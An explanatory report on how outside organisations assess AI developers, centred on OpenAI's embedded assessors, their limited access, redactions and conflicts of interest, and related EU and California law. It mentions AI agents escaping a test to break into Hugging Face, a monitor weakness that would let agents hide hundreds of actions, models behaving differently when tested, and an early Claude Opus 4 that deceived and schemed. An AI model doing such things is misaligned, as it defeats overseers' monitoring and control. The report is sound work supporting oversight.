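The developers also borrow from each other. OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Meta's framework partly inspired OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Shared methods make it easier to compare companies and spread good ideas quickly. But when two developers with similar frameworks both conclude that a model is below a threshold, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both frameworks may leave out the same danger.

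## What can outside assessors of AI developers see, and what can they stop?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations to assess it from inside: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Because all four are separate from OpenAI, they have an organisational independence that its Safety Advisory Group lacks. But outsiders who see only selected evidence can miss a problem as easily as insiders, and if they find one, they may have no way to make the company act.

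### Four jobs for an outsider

Model testing is the oldest form of outside assessment. Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they examined deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and the model's ability to work alone for long periods. These tests supplement the company's own and do not decide a model's risk level.

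Testing a nearly finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

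An outsider can also review the developer's own risk report to check whether the evidence supports its conclusion. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whole companies instead of single models. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could publish.

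A compliance audit would check whether a developer followed its own policy. For example, an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's framework required it to stop all work on Astra in August. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers this.

The last job is approving a release, as the FAA approves a new airliner. OpenAI's assessors appear to have no power to approve releases or delay training runs.

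| Job | Question | Does it exist for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can it do, and how does it behave? | Yes, and fairly common |
| Reviewing a risk report | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | Yes, on a small scale |
| Auditing compliance | Did the developer keep to its own policy? | Not part of OpenAI's four assessments |
| Approving a release | May the model go out? | Not a power of OpenAI's assessors |

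### What OpenAI agreed to show

The four assessments have different scopes, which OpenAI agreed with each organisation separately. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which successful attempts earn a reward.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
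| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

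Apollo's assessment is built around four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine OpenAI's control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this design, in which outsiders try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims.

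A definite claim is easier to refute than a general assurance. But the design has the same weakness as a list of failure modes, because assessors don't test for dangers that no claim covers. METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's own proposal, which was for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

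Time may limit assessors as much as access does. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise and a second one, of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027. Outside reviewers have sometimes had less than a week to assess a model before its release.

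Outside assessors can examine little in a short visit, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. METR reported that the agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would have taken about 1,170 hours, and three people working eight-hour days had 144. The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

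### Talking to employees

Assessors need to talk to staff as well as read documents, because people write down only what they think is worth recording. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

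How assessors find employees to interview matters more than how many they interview. Suppose five of 500 employees know about a serious problem. Assessors who interview 20 people chosen at random have a little under a one in five chance of reaching at least one of them. If the company chooses the 20, it can exclude all five, even unintentionally, by sending the people who know the official procedures best. If anyone may speak to the assessors in confidence, only one of the five needs to come forward. The requirement to involve OpenAI removes that confidentiality in the cases where an employee is most likely to want it.

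OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a process for getting official statements about things they hear informally. Apollo may publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo may be unable to publish an employee's warning if the evidence lies outside the agreed scope. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

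Three safety employees recently dismissed by OpenAI said the company was retreating from its promises on outside access. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three are not neutral, because they are in a dispute with their former employer, but they had seen the negotiations from inside. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other staff from speaking freely to assessors.

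### What the public learns

Some of the terms are better than those of a pilot that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had carried out between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

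OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had redacted anything. Under the November agreement, OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's findings, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

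This is an improvement, because a reader who knows that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight. But the reader still can't judge whether the redaction was reasonable. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a serious finding on security grounds, outsiders have to trust either the assessor or the company.

### Who chooses, who pays and who settles disputes

OpenAI chose the four organisations, and in many cases it approves each member of their teams. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it because it is unfavourable. An assessor who suspects that "security" is a pretext would need to see the withheld material to prove it.

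Payment arrangements for the November assessments are less clear. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's 2025 policy on outside testing, wrote that OpenAI compensated assessors with money or subsidised computing power and never tied payment to favourable results. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to favour OpenAI, but assessors may still hope for future work, which depends on the company's goodwill. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on studies of OpenAI's models, including training methods for preventing deception, so some Apollo staff may now assess work they helped to develop.

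OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, for cooling-off periods and for resolving disputes. A cooling-off period normally prevents someone from moving straight between jobs where loyalties could conflict, but it would do little about the larger temptation of a buyout. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor still has a financial interest in its relationship with a company that might buy it.

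The first public dispute over the arrangements came within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

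Both descriptions could be accurate. A full training run contains a great deal of evidence about whether training encouraged bad behaviour, but it can't show whether models misbehaved later, while OpenAI's staff were using them, which was one of Apollo's four questions. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo could make the dispute public because it had negotiated the right to describe its limits, but publicity was its main means of pressure.

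### Anthropic's commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards controlling the pace of AI development, and committed the company to that step whatever its competitors did. Altman then pledged to match the commitment, with "employee-like access". In a second essay, Amodei later set out five elements that he thought AI legislation should contain. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes that essay and steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

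A pledge of employee-level access leaves many details open. Employees can read internal discussions, ask colleagues questions without a lawyer's approval and notice things outside their current assignment, but they usually have to keep what they learn confidential. An embedded evaluator needs the same freedoms and also the right to publish, so "employee-like" access is too weak a standard in that respect. Anthropic's programme should face the same questions as OpenAI's about who chooses the interviews and who controls the report.

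Anthropic has also made outside review part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version it adopted in February 2026 provides for regular Risk Reports, and for outside experts to review some of them with few or no redactions and comment publicly. In its review of the earlier sabotage report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. This kind of review is useful even when the conclusion stands, because a weak argument may fail for the next model. But the reviewer starts with the company's account and may overlook what it leaves out. QinetiQ should have done more to prevent this with the Nimrod.

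### When an assessor objects

Apollo had openly opposed a release before. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it deceived and schemed so often. Anthropic published this advice in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), reported that it had since largely fixed the problem, and then released a later version.

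This is fairly good evidence that outside testing can reveal a serious fault and that a developer will disclose it. It is weaker evidence that the assessor changed the outcome, because Anthropic was still training the model and might have found the fault anyway. Apollo's objection also did not determine the model's risk level. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making biological or other mass-casualty weapons.

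The METR and Redwood pilot also led to changes. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. An agreement could easily require the same evaluators to repeat their attacks after the fixes. Without that step, readers have only the company's word that the weaknesses are gone.

The assessor could not have stopped the developer from going ahead in either case. The FAA specialists who objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cable were in a similar position, though an AI assessor may be able to publish an objection at once.

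### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are separate from Article 6, which concerns AI systems for particular uses.

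The EU AI Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, generally agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the models it covers. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searched early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception allows for the shortage of experts, but it weakens the requirement most when new models arrive faster than evaluators can examine them.

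The European Commission's powers come closer to a veto than anything OpenAI's assessors have. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Under the Act as adopted, it has been able to impose fines since August 2026, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they offer little protection against a model that escapes during a test before release.

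California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting accurately that outsiders had little involvement. OpenAI's framework for both this law and the European Code covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

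As introduced in 2025, another California bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register can help customers avoid dishonest auditors, but it doesn't give auditors any more access.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its November assessments to this accord. The link is plausible because the accord calls for outside assessment of safety controls. The accord is also easier for the company to meet than Altman's promise of employee-like access, and no court can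 enforce either.

A lawsuit may let the state read evidence that assessors can't see. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Each side in a lawsuit can normally ask the court to order the other to hand over relevant documents, including internal messages. But the state would get this access only after harm has led to a case, and perhaps years later.

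### How much should assessors see?

Developers have good reasons to limit assessors' access. A competitor could gain a lot from the details of how a company trains its models, and a thief could misuse a stolen model that has no safeguards. Reuters reported that AI companies fear assessors' staff could take such information to rivals. Every extra person with access adds some risk, and because evaluators are scarce, they are likely to work for several competing developers.

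A narrow scope can also be justified for reasons other than secrecy. A small team given every record in the company might cover too much to establish anything. OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, defended the arrangement by saying that assessors had access to the tools and models that mattered most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". The overloaded investigators of the Hugging Face incident would probably partly agree. Assessors working on agreed questions can also reach an answer before the next model replaces the one they are studying.

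Critics reply that the company should not choose the questions. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An assessor can look around first and then focus on the training run that seems most worrying. If the developer picks the run, the public learns whether that part of the company's work is safe, but not how typical it is. Financial dependence makes this worse, because an assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to accept the narrow question without protest.

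The summer pilot suggests that the two sides are closer on confidentiality than they seem. METR's and Redwood's researchers used OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them on site. Because these precautions limit what assessors can take away, a company could let them see more at modest extra risk. Sharing Slack is harder because it contains personal and commercial conversations, but a company could let assessors search it on the premises under the same conditions.

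The developers' better argument against letting assessors block a release is that a mistaken objection could delay a useful model for months, while the assessor would lose nothing from the delay. An assessor with a veto would also face much heavier pressure from companies and governments, and might raise fewer doubts as a result. However, Apollo warned in its principles that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions.

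A duty to respond would be a compromise between letting an assessor hold up a release indefinitely and letting the developer ignore the assessor's objection. If an assessor objected in writing, the developer would have to wait a fixed time, say ten working days, and publish its answer, with any dangerous details removed, before going ahead. The assessor could also use that time to check whether a claimed fix works. The delay would have to apply to training and internal use as well as to release, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still inside a test.
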